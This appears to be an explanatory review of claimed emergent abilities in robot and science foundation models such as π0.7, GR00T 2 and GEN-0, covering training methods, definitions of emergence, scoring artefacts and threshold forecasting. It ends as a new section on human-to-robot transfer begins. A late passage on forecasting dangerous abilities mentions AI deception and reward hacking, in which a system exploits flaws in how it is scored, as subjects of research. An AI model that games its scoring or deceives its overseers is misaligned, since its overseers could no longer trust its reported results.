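# Emergent behaviour of large models in robotic manipulation and scientific discovery

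## How robot models and science models are built and trained

A foundation model is a large neural network that its developers train on broad data and then use, or adapt, for many tasks. Developers now build robot controllers and scientific tools in much the same way as chatbots. Since 2025 they have reported that some of these models do things nobody trained them to do. For example, *π0.7* (2026), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, describes a robot that was asked to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task for which the company had recorded no demonstrations. The robot got partway when given only the instruction and much further when a person talked it through the steps. A long search of the training data then turned up two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer. To judge whether the model gained a new ability or reused old ones in a new order, we first need to know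 what data went into it and what its training rewarded.

### From camera images to movements

π0.7 is a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes in camera images and an instruction and puts out robot movements. Developers usually make one by starting from a vision-language model, a network that already answers questions about pictures because it has trained on images and text from the web, and training it further on recordings of robots at work. Ai, Amin and colleagues, in *π0.7*, the technical paper on the air fryer model, started from a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers, or weights, that training sets) and attached a smaller network of 860 million parameters, the "action expert", to produce the movements.

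For each prediction, π0.7 receives a written prompt, the positions of the robot's joints, and images from up to four cameras, with up to six frames per camera taken one second apart. It outputs an action chunk, a sequence of 50 future movement commands. Most of the company's robots carry out 50 commands a second, so a chunk covers one second of motion. The robot executes only the first 15 or 25 commands before the model predicts a new chunk from newer images, so the robot can correct for a slipping grasp or a moved cup. At that rate, a five-minute kitchen task takes between 600 and 1,000 predictions.

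The training objective is imitation. In the notation of Ai and colleagues it is

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\log \pi_\theta\left(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_{t-T:t},\, C_t\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, and $D$ is the collection of recordings. The term $a_{t:t+H}$ is the chunk of movements the robot in the recording made from time $t$ onwards, $o_{t-T:t}$ is what its cameras and joint sensors registered up to that moment, and $C_t$ is the prompt, in the simplest case an instruction such as "clean up the kitchen". Training adjusts the weights to make the recorded movements as probable as possible, given the sensor readings and prompt that went with them.

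The formula contains no term for task success or for tasks outside the recordings. A VLA's behaviour on an unrecorded task is a by-product of how the network fits the recorded ones, which is why it surprises developers and is hard for them to explain.

A model trained purely by imitation copies clumsy demonstrations as faithfully as good ones. Ai and colleagues addressed this by adding labels to the prompt. The labels give each training recording's length, its quality on a scale from 1 to 5, and whether the robot made a mistake in that stretch. In deployment, the operators always prompt for quality 5 and no mistakes. To test whether the labels mattered, the researchers trained eight versions of the model on laundry-folding data, using the best 30%, 50%, 80% or all of the recordings, with and without labels. The labelled versions kept improving as lower-quality recordings were added, while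 the unlabelled ones could get worse.

The prompt can also include a picture, generated by a separate model, of what the scene should look like a few seconds later. Another network can break a long task into short instructions. So "the model" in a robotics report may be two or three networks working together, and an ability may come from any of them.

### What flow matching adds

The earliest VLAs generated movements as tokens, the units of text that a language model predicts. As Physical Intelligence's *VLAs that Train Fast, Run Fast, and Generalize Better* (2025) explains, models such as RT-2 and OpenVLA divided the range of each joint angle into fixed bins and gave each bin its own token. This worked for picking up objects, but it was too coarse for delicate work, and it was too slow because the model had to produce the tokens one after another.

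*π0* (2024), the first model in the series that led to π0.7, used flow matching instead, a method that generates a whole chunk of continuous values at once. During training the computer takes a recorded chunk $A$ and mixes it with random noise $\varepsilon$ in some proportion $\tau$ between 0 and 1:

$$A^\tau = \tau A + (1-\tau)\,\varepsilon$$

The network receives this mixture, along with the images and the prompt, and learns to predict the direction $A - \varepsilon$, which leads from the noise to the real movement. To control a robot, the network starts from pure noise and follows its predicted directions for a few steps (five in π0.7) to produce a usable chunk.

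The random start matters because there is often more than one right way to move. Suppose half the demonstrators reached around a bottle on the left and half on the right. A network that learned to output a single best guess could settle on the average of the two, straight into the bottle. With flow matching, some noise samples lead to the left-hand path and others to the right-hand one. (Strictly, flow matching optimizes an approximate lower bound on the log-probability in the formula above, not the log-probability itself. For understanding the experiments the difference hardly matters.)

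Adding a movement module to a vision-language model can damage the model's existing abilities. In one of Physical Intelligence's tests, a robot told to put a spoon into a dish container grabbed a piece of trash instead. The company said that training signals from the new module had disrupted the model's handling of language. It blocked those signals from reaching the vision-language model and trained that model on movements written as tokens. The resulting system needed 7.5 times fewer training steps than π0 on a table-clearing task. In a related test with objects absent from the robot data, continued training on web images and text raised performance more than any other ingredient. This suggests that an apparently new robot skill, such as using an air fryer, can come partly from pictures and captions that have nothing to do with robots.

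### Where the training data come from

The most direct source of training data is teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot remotely while a computer records the images and commands. These recordings contain exactly what the imitation objective requires, but each hour of data takes an hour of an operator's and a robot's time. Collecting data with handheld grippers is cheaper. A person does the task with a copy of the robot's gripper, and the path of the copy is used in place of the robot's. Human video, usually from a head-mounted camera, is cheaper still and far more varied, but it contains no robot commands.

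Robots also produce training data. Ai and colleagues trained π0.7 on attempts by earlier versions of their models, including failed ones. Some of those earlier versions had been trained on single tasks with reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that adjusts a model's weights according to a score for the outcome. π0.7 acquired some of their skill by imitating their attempts. Models also learn what things look like and what people call them from web images and text, which contain no movement data.

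The chip maker NVIDIA arranged the data for its robot model GR00T N1 as a "data pyramid", with web data and human video at the base, synthetic data in the middle and real-robot recordings at the top, according to *HubEgo-100K* (2026), a paper introducing a collection of first-person work videos. The base is much larger for the successor, GR00T 2, which NVIDIA presented in November 2026. *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (易, 2026), a report for the Chinese outlet Huxiu, lists about 403,000 hours of first-person human video, 10,000 hours of handheld-gripper demonstrations and 23,500 hours of teleoperation. First-person human video thus accounts for more than nine-tenths of these hours.

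One way to train a robot model on video without commands is to estimate the position of the person's hand in every frame and convert it into joint positions for a robot hand. Another is to use a world action model, such as GR00T 2, which predicts future camera images and robot movements together. When a robot pushes a part into a slot, for example, the model has to predict both the path of the arm and what happens to the part on contact. A video of a person doing the same thing has no arm commands to predict, but the model can still learn from predicting the future images. NVIDIA builds such models on a video-generating network instead of the vision-language one, arguing that predicting how scenes change teaches a robot some physics before it moves.

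The mixture of training data makes the opening question harder to answer. A researcher could list every task a model had trained on when the data was a few hundred teleoperated demonstrations, but nobody can do that for 400,000 hours of video plus a good part of the web.

### Two kinds of science model

Some science models are trained on scientific measurements, such as protein sequences. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. Developers can hide some of the letters in a very large number of known proteins and train a network to fill them in. Which letter fits depends on how the chain folds and what the protein does, so the network learns patterns that help predict, for example, whether a mutation will stop the protein from working. Like the robot model, the network is trained to assign high probability to the recorded data.

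Other models of this kind learn from gene activity, the record of which genes a single cell is using and how strongly. Rizvi, Levine and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Large Language Models For Next-Generation Single-Cell Analysis*, converted these records to text and trained language models on more than a billion tokens of them, mixed with biological writing and descriptions of the samples. Their largest model, C2S-Scale, has 27 billion parameters. Among other uses, it can predict how a cell's gene activity will change in response to a drug, and a laboratory can test that prediction.

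The other kind is a general language model, which can also answer emails and write software. Developers connect it to tools such as a literature search, a database or a program that runs code. The model writes a query or code, the tool returns the result as new input, and the cycle repeats, sometimes for hours. The output may be a hypothesis with reasons for it, an analysis of a dataset, a mathematical proof or a plan for an experiment. Developers can also run several copies as a team, each with different instructions. One copy drafts hypotheses, another looks for evidence against them, a third ranks the hypotheses that remain, and the best go into another round.

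The boundary between models trained on scientific measurements and general language models is loose. C2S-Scale's training data, for example, also includes biological writing. But researchers face different problems in judging whether each kind of model has produced something new. A model of gene activity trains on a finite set of measurements, and researchers can ask whether a particular cell type or drug was in it. A general language model has trained on a large share of everything published and may retrieve more while it works. Its hypothesis may therefore be a new inference or may repeat a paragraph from an obscure paper, and researchers can't tell which from the hypothesis alone.

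General language models have also begun to control robots directly, so the division between robot models and science models is becoming less clear. 易 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 74.8% on RoboLab-120, a benchmark of robot tasks, but took 18.56 seconds per inference. A fast version of GR00T 2 takes about 0.124 seconds to predict its next movements. The slower model may be adequate for work that allows pauses between movements. In a common compromise, it plans and checks the work while a specialized model moves the arm.

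### Pretraining, fine-tuning, zero-shot use and in-context learning

Claims about new abilities depend heavily on the stage at which a model met the task, if it met it at all.

Pretraining is the first and broadest stage. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) uses the EgoScale project as a case study. EgoScale's developers pretrained a model for a robot hand on 20,854 hours of human video. They then trained it on about 50 hours of human recordings whose cameras matched the robot's and about 4 hours of recordings from the robot itself, and finally on particular tasks. The robot's recordings are a tiny fraction of the total, but without them the results would be hard to interpret, because they connect what the video shows to one specific machine.

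Fine-tuning changes a pretrained model's weights by training it further on a smaller, selected dataset. A company that wants a robot arm to pack its boxes might record some demonstrations and fine-tune a general model on them. Physical Intelligence began offering this as a service in October 2026. Success on a task after fine-tuning shows that the model learns quickly, but not that it can do tasks it was never trained on.

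In zero-shot use, a model performs a task without a training example of it or a demonstration at the time. 易 reports that GR00T 2 had an average zero-shot success rate of 40% on 50 tasks that the target robot had never carried out. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026), NVIDIA's own announcement, reports that the model completed 40 of 50 tasks at least once. The two figures are compatible but have quite different implications for a user, because a robot can complete most tasks once and still fail more often than it succeeds.

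A "zero-shot" claim is also only as reliable as the developers' knowledge of their training data. Ai and colleagues kept recordings from their generalization tests out of π0.7's training set. They still write that they cannot definitively separate seen tasks from unseen ones, because a related skill may appear in the data under another label or incidentally during another task.

In-context learning is picking up a task from examples in the model's input, with no change to the weights. A chemist might give a language model five molecules with their measured solubilities and ask it to estimate the solubility of a sixth. The model does not retain what it learned once the examples are removed from the input. For a robot, the equivalent would be to put a recording of someone hanging up a mug into the input and have the robot hang up another mug.

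A recorded demonstration has to fit in the model's input, and π0.7's six frames per camera cover only about five seconds, too short for most demonstrations. Docca mentions an NVIDIA method, RoboTTT, that lets a robot model use a history of images and movements about a thousand times longer. When a robot is reported to have learned from one demonstration, the developers may have either placed the demonstration in the model's input or fine-tuned the model on it. Either method could produce GR00T 2's average success rate of 71% with a single demonstration per task.

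## What "emergent" means and whether sudden thresholds are real

Developers often call results like these emergent. Researchers use the word in at least four ways, and a result can be emergent in one sense but not the others. Each sense requires different evidence, so it helps to define them before assessing a claim.

### Four meanings of the word

The best-known definition comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Having the ability means scoring clearly better than random guessing. On a graph of performance against model size, the curve stays flat at chance level up to some point and then climbs. Three-digit addition is a standard example. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites accuracies of 1% for a model with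 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. Wei and colleagues add that nobody could have predicted such an ability by simply extrapolating from the smaller models. They do not treat the threshold as fixed, since better training data can lower it. According to Krakauer and colleagues, most of the roughly 100 papers in the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) use "emergent" for sudden gains of this kind.

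Other researchers call an ability emergent if the developers did not explicitly train the model for it. Checking this requires looking at the training data and objective, not comparing models of different sizes. Krakauer and colleagues list claims of this type about numerical understanding, analogies and legal reasoning. The word "explicitly" makes the definition too broad, because a language model's pretraining rewards only text prediction. Almost everything the model can do would therefore qualify, including addition, even though the web contains many worked sums. π0.7's use of the air fryer is emergent in this sense if we ignore the two recordings in its training data of a robot closing an air fryer.

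An ability can also be called emergent because it surprised the people who built the model. Emergence in this sense depends on their expectations, which can change while the model stays the same. Wei and colleagues report that GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its makers suspected the architecture or the training objective and suggested building a different kind of model. Google then trained PaLM, a larger model without those changes, and it beat chance. A forecast written down before a test is better evidence of surprise than a developer's recollection afterwards.

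Complexity scientists use the term differently. Krakauer and colleagues speak of emergence when a simpler, higher-level description of a system becomes available and still predicts what the system will do. They call the step from many details to a few summary quantities coarse-graining, and it need not happen suddenly. For example, one could in principle predict how water flows by tracking the position and momentum of every molecule, but fluid dynamics predicts it from a few bulk quantities, such as mass and pressure.

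One account of emergence has five conditions, at least some of which should hold. Adding more of the same parts produces a new organization (scaling), or a small change in some quantity tips the system into a new state (criticality). The system may work with a compressed representation of its data (compression) or discover a small set of components for encoding regularities (novel bases). What it gains from one task may also help with different ones (generalization).

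Krakauer and colleagues set a higher bar for emergence in trained networks than in crystals or liquids. A quartz crystal produces an electric charge under pressure because of how its atoms bond, and nobody designed it to. A language model, by contrast, takes in structured knowledge from a very large body of text, and training adjusts each of its weights individually. If training has in effect programmed a behaviour, they see little reason to call it emergent, and they ask for evidence from inside the network that a simpler description has formed. By this standard, a larger training set weakens a claim of emergence because it leaves less for the model to infer, which is a problem for such claims about robot models trained on hundreds of thousands of hours of video.

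In practice, a behaviour often meets one of these definitions but not another. Wei and colleagues describe models that researchers fine-tuned to write out the intermediate steps of eight-digit additions. Writing out the steps helped only in models with about 40 million parameters or more, so the benefit depended on size, but the researchers had trained for it directly. By contrast, researchers trained OthelloGPT only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello and found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. They had not trained it to do that, and the finding did not involve comparing models of different sizes. Krakauer and colleagues consider this only a possible example of emergence in their own sense, because another study described the representation as a large "bag of heuristics" and the evidence that the network uses it to predict moves is weak.

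The air fryer result is evidence about the effect of size only if smaller versions of π0.7 fail at the same task. It also doesn't show how the network is organized internally.

### The argument that scoring creates the jumps

Sudden thresholds are part of the definition of emergence based on model size. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these thresholds result from how researchers score the models' answers.

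Their argument starts from loss, a number that is high when a model gives little probability to the correct next token and low when it gives a lot. Loss usually falls smoothly as models grow. For illustration they let it follow a power law in the number of parameters $N$, with constants $c > 0$ and $\alpha < 0$:

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}$$

A model with loss $L$ gives the correct token a probability of $e^{-L}$, so this probability rises smoothly too. Now suppose the answer to a question is $K$ tokens long, for instance the five digits of a sum, and the model gets a point only if all of them are right. If errors on different tokens are independent, the chance of a point is

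$$\text{Accuracy}(N) \approx \left(e^{-L(N)}\right)^{K} = e^{-K (N/c)^{\alpha}}$$

Because of the exponent $K$, accuracy stays near zero until the model is quite reliable on single tokens, then climbs steeply. Two limits on measurement make the rise look even sharper. A test with 100 questions can't measure an accuracy of 0.1%, so small models appear to have no ability. Researchers also have few large models to test. Schaeffer and colleagues had access to four sizes of GPT-3, and the largest was 26 times the size of the next.

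"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested GPT-3 models of different sizes on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. On answers of four or five digits, exact-match accuracy jumped as the models grew. Performance improved smoothly when the same answers were scored by edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to change to correct the answer. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match.

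The researchers also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests for language models. More than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed there appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scoring rules. One required an exact match, and the other gave a point only if the model's top choice among several options was correct. The count proves little by itself, since a popular scoring rule will collect more claims of every sort. Stronger evidence comes from LaMDA, a Google model family, whose jumps disappeared when the researchers rescored them with the Brier score, which takes into account how much probability the model gave to each option. The researchers also created jumps in image models that improved smoothly. They did this by counting an image as reconstructed only if the error fell below a cutoff.

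Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that some claimed emergent abilities are illusions, but they don't rule out emergent abilities altogether. They also concede that token errors are not really independent, though this matters little for the general shape of the curve. I think many readers will be more doubtful about the inference from overall loss to performance on a single task. Loss averaged over billions of tokens can fall smoothly even when the model acquires particular skills suddenly.

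### A ten-step robot task

The same arithmetic applies to robots, with steps in place of tokens. Loading an air fryer might take ten steps, from grasping the handle to pushing the basket back in. If each step independently has the same chance of success and any failure ends the attempt, the robot's overall success rate is that chance raised to the tenth power.

| Reliability per step | Success rate on the whole task | Task progress (average share of steps completed) |
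|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% | 36% |
| 0.90 | 35% | 59% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 76% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 95% |

Raising per-step reliability from 0.80 to 0.90 halves the errors at each step and triples the success rate. A company that reported only whole-task success for two successive models could present this as a breakthrough, although each movement had improved only modestly. Task progress also rises, but by less. Small numbers of trials add to the effect. A robot with 0.70 reliability per step completes the whole task 2.8% of the time, and in 20 attempts it has a 56% chance of never succeeding. Observers would probably conclude that it could not do the task.

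Real robots break these assumptions. A badly placed camera can spoil several steps at once, and a robot may notice a failed grasp and try again. If a robot with a reliability of 0.80 per step gets one retry at each step, its reliability per step rises to 0.96 and its success rate on the whole task rises from 11% to 66%. That increase comes from a new ability, recognizing its own failure. A steep curve can therefore reflect a new ability or only appear to, and recording the individual steps is the way to tell which.

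There is also a practical objection to treating such jumps as illusions. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) points out that in many practical and policy settings, the measure people care about may be all-or-nothing. For example, a robot that completes nine of the ten steps for cooking a sweet potato but doesn't close the fryer has still failed the task.

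### Thresholds that survive a change of scoring

In 2022, before Schaeffer and colleagues made a similar argument, Wei and colleagues considered whether sudden jumps might come from how answers are scored. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that loss improved in small models even while accuracy stayed near chance. But they thought scoring was an incomplete explanation, because jumps also occurred on classification tests, which don't require long answers that could be partly right. Schaeffer and colleagues could reply that classification answers are still scored as right or wrong. Later experiments have therefore used continuous measures to look for thresholds.

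Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same text and tested them at intervals on 12 sets of questions. On eight of the sets, performance improved steadily from the start. On the other four, which consisted of exam questions and mathematical word problems in English and Chinese, models of all three sizes stayed at chance until their pretraining loss fell to about 2.2, then improved gradually. On the two sets of exam questions, the threshold remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with the probability the model gave to the correct option.

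The Brier score results were less clear-cut because the score improved somewhat even before the threshold. Du and colleagues do not count all of that improvement as progress on the task, since a model can improve its Brier score just by becoming less confident in its wrong answers.

These results support a threshold in loss rather than model size, so a small model can cross it with enough training. Du and colleagues cite LLaMA-13B, which outperformed the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, because it had more training text and better filtering. They therefore propose calling an ability emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. The value of 2.2 applies only to their own training text and way of dividing it into tokens. In this experiment, performance starts to improve at a definite point and then improves at an ordinary pace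 rather than jumping.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small networks of different sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. They repeated the training with hundreds of random seeds, the numbers that determine a network's starting weights and the order of its training data. At many sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that had learned to add the longer numbers and one that had not, with few in between. As the networks grew, a larger share of runs succeeded.

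This explains how a sudden jump can come from a gradual change. Suppose 30% of runs succeed at one size and 60% at the next. The probability of success has only doubled, but the typical run has gone from failure to success, so a laboratory that trained one model of each size would probably report a threshold between them. Zhao and colleagues did find an abrupt change at the minimum size for the skill, which was well below the size at which most runs acquired it. Successful runs first appeared once the networks had three layers or, when the researchers varied the width, two attention heads per layer. An attention head determines which earlier tokens the network draws on.

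The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token in each answer, so all-or-nothing scoring did not create them. The researchers found the same split in a real language model with half a billion parameters. They reset its upper layers and retrained it 80 times on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions, varying the share of questions. With 5% questions, most runs scored near zero. With 10%, the runs split, and above 20%, all of them did about as well as guessing or better. A score near zero on a multiple-choice test means that the model isn't giving valid answers, so the sudden improvement came largely from learning the answer format, although accuracy alone could make it look like a gain in knowledge.

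The findings on seeds and on loss are in tension. If loss determines ability, two runs with equal loss should have the same skills, but Zhao and colleagues explicitly challenge the idea that effects of scale are this predictable. A difference in measurement partly reconciles the findings. Du and colleagues measured averages over broad exams, in which variation in separate skills can even out, while Zhao and colleagues mostly measured narrow skills.

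In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked inside the networks at the moment a skill appeared. They used Pythia, a series of language models with copies saved throughout training, and compared ten runs at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. All ten runs learned it at each of the two largest sizes, while some smaller models never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but the timing varied between runs. Within a single run, the probability of the correct answer stayed very low and then jumped between one saved copy and the next.

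At the same time as the leap, some attention heads that had spread their attention almost evenly began to attend to the previous token, or to the token to be copied. Baherwani and colleagues inserted the attention patterns of 16 heads from just after the leap into the saved copy of the model from just before it, and the earlier copy could then do most of what the later one could. This is the kind of internal evidence that Krakauer and colleagues ask for, because "find the previous occurrence and copy what followed" is a far shorter description than a list of weights. However, the main experiments tested only one prompt per task, and most of the saved copies are 1,000 training steps apart, so "abrupt" here means within about 1,000 of 143,000 steps.

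*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures of a model's output, including word length and vocabulary. By mid-2026 a middle position had formed. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, attributes many reported jumps partly to the choice of measure or to a mixture of tasks, but accepts others as real transitions that occur as model size or training time increases. The experiments above support that view, though the best evidence for real transitions comes from small models and narrow skills. Training hundreds of copies of a large model costs too much, so commercial models usually have only one training run per size, which leaves no way to tell a real threshold from the effect of a lucky random seed.

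### GEN-0 and the claim of a threshold in robotics

In robotics, Generalist AI claimed a size threshold in *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, published in November 2025. The company trained GEN-0 on 270,000 hours of real-world manipulation from homes, warehouses and workplaces, and said it was adding more than 10,000 hours a week.

Generalist AI reports that models with 1 billion parameters stopped improving early in training, which it calls ossification. Models with 6 and 7 billion parameters kept improving, the larger one more so. The company describes this as a "phase transition" in the models' capacity for intelligence. Language-model researchers had seen ossification in networks of only around 10 million parameters, and Generalist AI takes the difference as a sign that physical skill needs more computation than abstract reasoning.

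The company based its claim on next-action prediction error, the gap between the movements a model predicts and those in a recording. It measured this error on one long task that it had kept out of the training data. Because the measure is continuous, the argument of Schaeffer and colleagues does not account for the result. But prediction error does not directly measure whether a model can do a task. If there are two good ways around a bottle, a model that goes left when the person in the recording went right has a large error but may do the job perfectly well. To claim an emergent ability in the sense of Wei and colleagues, Generalist AI would have to show small models failing at a task on a real robot and larger ones succeeding.

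It is not obvious that the curves show a transition at all. Language-model researchers commonly describe loss with a formula that Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give as

$$L(p, d) = \epsilon + \frac{\zeta}{p^{\iota}} + \frac{\eta}{d^{\kappa}}$$

where $p$ is the number of parameters, $d$ is the amount of data and the Greek letters are constants. As the data grow, the last term shrinks towards zero and the loss levels off at $\epsilon + \zeta/p^{\iota}$. This floor is higher for a small model than for a large one. So a model with 1 billion parameters should flatten out while one with 7 billion goes on improving, and nothing in the formula is sudden. Ossification would be something further if the small model levelled off sooner, or at a higher error, than a smooth law fitted to the other sizes would predict. Generalist AI has not published such a comparison.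 The sizes it discusses also leave the location of any transition open, anywhere between 1 and 6 billion parameters.

Poor tuning is another possibility. Lourie and colleagues trained language models of 4 million to 268 million parameters with many combinations of hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate. Only 7.9% of the combinations came close to the best achievable loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. They could see no scaling law with 4 combinations per size, and needed 256 for an accurate one. Small models can therefore look worse than they are because nobody found good settings for them. The comparison with GEN-0 is only suggestive, because these were language models and smaller than any version of GEN-0 under discussion, but Generalist AI doesn't say how it tuned each size.

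The company's other results are about data, and I find these easier to accept, would be a fair reaction from most roboticists. For a sufficiently large model, the error on a task after fine-tuning followed a power law in the amount of pretraining data $D$:

$$L(D) = \left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{\alpha_D}$$

Here $D_c$ and $\alpha_D$ are constants for the task. Each doubling of the data divides the error by the same factor, so the company can estimate how many recordings it would need to reach a given error on a task such as handling clothes. Under the formula, the error approaches zero as the data grows. This can't hold indefinitely, because two people who record the same task never move in exactly the same way, and no amount of data makes that variation predictable.

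Generalist AI also ran blind comparisons on real robots. More pretraining data raised the average success rate when the company fine-tuned its models on only 5.6 hours of task-specific recordings. The best results, up to 99% success, combined the full pretraining data with more than 550 hours of such recordings. These tests compared amounts of data, so they do not show whether a robot with a 1-billion-parameter model fails where one with a larger model succeeds.

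The company did not release the model's weights or dataset with the announcement. It reported computing power only relative to the 7-billion-parameter model, and did not report how many times it trained each size. The last omission is serious, given what Zhao and colleagues found about seeds. GEN-0 is reasonable evidence that larger robot models make better use of very large datasets, but weak evidence that any ability appears at a threshold. The same questions apply to the reported threshold for learning from human video and to the claimed effect of scale in the cell model C2S-Scale.

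### Predicting an ability before it appears

For people who test models for dangerous abilities, predicting a threshold matters more than knowing whether it is an artefact of scoring. Snell and colleagues mention deception, help with biological weapons and malicious software as abilities that policymakers would need time to prepare for. Testing for such abilities after they appear is slow. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) discusses "uplift" studies, which measure how much a model helps people do something harmful. Large studies with human participants can take months, while leading models change from week to week.

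The simplest forecast, extending a scaling curve, is often unreliable for individual tasks. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance followed a simple function of loss on only 18 of them (39%). On the rest, performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, fluctuated, showed no trend or improved suddenly. The trend could also depend on details of the experimental set-up. Performance on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell in one group's models but followed a clean curve in another's.

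*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports nearly the opposite: benchmark accuracy follows a simple law in training compute, the amount of calculation used in training. The disagreement is partly about conditions, since forecasts work best when researchers keep the training recipe fixed and the models already score above chance. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes predicting accuracy at 1.4 million training steps from the first 80,000, about 18 times ahead in compute, using other task-specific measures that change more smoothly. As Snell and colleagues note, the hard case is a task on which every existing model still scores at chance. The accuracy curve is then flat, which is compatible with a jump soon or no jump at all.

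Their own method tries to get information out of these models by fine-tuning them on the task. They model performance as flat down to some loss $E$ and then rising in a straight line:

$$\text{Performance} = A \cdot \max(E - L,\, 0) + B$$

$L$ is the model's pretraining loss, $B$ is the score from guessing and $A$ is the slope. Snell and colleagues found that fine-tuning moves the bend $E$ towards weaker models, and that more fine-tuning data moves it further. They therefore fine-tuned copies of a small model on varying amounts of data $D$ and fitted what they call an emergence law:

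$$E(D) = k \,(\log D)^{\alpha} + C$$

They then reduced $D$ to the handful of examples one would put in a prompt. The resulting $E$ predicts how low the loss must go before a model can do the task without fine-tuning.

The researchers tested this method on four benchmarks where larger models had already passed the threshold, so they could check the predictions. The predicted loss was within 0.1 nats (the usual unit of loss) of the true value each time, and in some cases the method predicted results for models with up to four times the compute. That range is useful but short, since PaLM, which beat chance on Word in Context, had about five times the compute of the largest models that had failed at it. The method also needs training examples of the ability. These are easy to find for word problems, but a laboratory that wanted to forecast whether a model could help with a biological weapon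 would have to collect examples of such help and train a model on them.

Another approach is to monitor the network's internal components during training. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 copies of a two-layer network that learned to continue repeated sequences. Before the ability appeared, each network formed an attention head that attends to the previous token, the same kind of component that Baherwani and colleagues observed. The head formed a median of 975 steps before the ability, about 15% of the training run. A rule based on the training loss ranked the runs just as accurately but gave only 50 steps of warning. Howe then applied his forecasting rule, unchanged, to new networks. The ability appeared within the predicted 300-step window in 10 of 10 runs with a wider network and 9 of 10 with a different artificial language.

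Howe also tried to make the warning fail. He built a language in which looking at the previous token is useful for other reasons, and networks in which the ability could not form. The warning went off in all ten of these networks. The false alarms stopped when he also required an early sign in the network's behaviour. The warning therefore depends on knowing how the ability works inside the network. Researchers know this for copying a sequence, but they have no comparable account of planning a cyberattack or operating an air fryer.

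Forecasts of behaviour in larger systems are at an earlier stage. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, describes a model that uses measurements from training to predict reward hacking, in which an AI system exploits flaws in how it is scored. The model's predictions scored 0.82 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. That may be accurate enough for choosing which training runs to examine more closely, though the model would miss some cases and raise false alarms.

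Even a correct forecast of a pretrained model's abilities may understate what the model can do by the time it reaches users. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that later training often brings out latent abilities, so models with similar compute can differ considerably. A model may fail a test only because nobody has yet trained or prompted it to show the ability. Fine-tuning the model on the task, as Snell and colleagues do, is one way to check.

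*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes a cheaper stopgap. Researchers would fit a formula to existing uplift studies, then use it to predict how much harmful help a model provides based on its scores on ordinary public benchmarks. They could estimate a new version's uplift within hours and save human trials for spot checks and for cases where the estimate crosses a danger threshold. This seems sensible for small updates, but the coefficients would come from older models. If none of those models could provide a certain kind of help, there would be no data for predicting when a new one will.

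## Transferring skills from people and from other robots

Transfer between embodiments means that a model uses what it learned from one body to control another. The source can be a different robot or a person whose hands appear on video. Developers want this because human video is cheap and re-recording every task for each new robot arm is expensive. One prominent claim of emergence in robotics is that models can learn from human video only after training on enough robot data.

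Transfer is hard because the same task can require different movements on different hardware. A long arm can drop a shirt into a bag from above, while a short one may need a second arm to hold the bag open. A gripper with two flat fingers can't hold a playing card the way a hand does. A heavy arm has more inertia, so commands that suit a light arm may make it overshoot. Camera positions also differ, so the model receives different images of the same cup on the same table.

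Physical Intelligence's *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in VLAs* (2025) calls the difference between people and robots a "domain gap". Earlier researchers tried to close it by masking out parts of the image, using generative models to turn human hands into robot hands, or building robots that move more like people. These methods can work, but each limits which tasks or robots can be used.

### Human hands as one more robot

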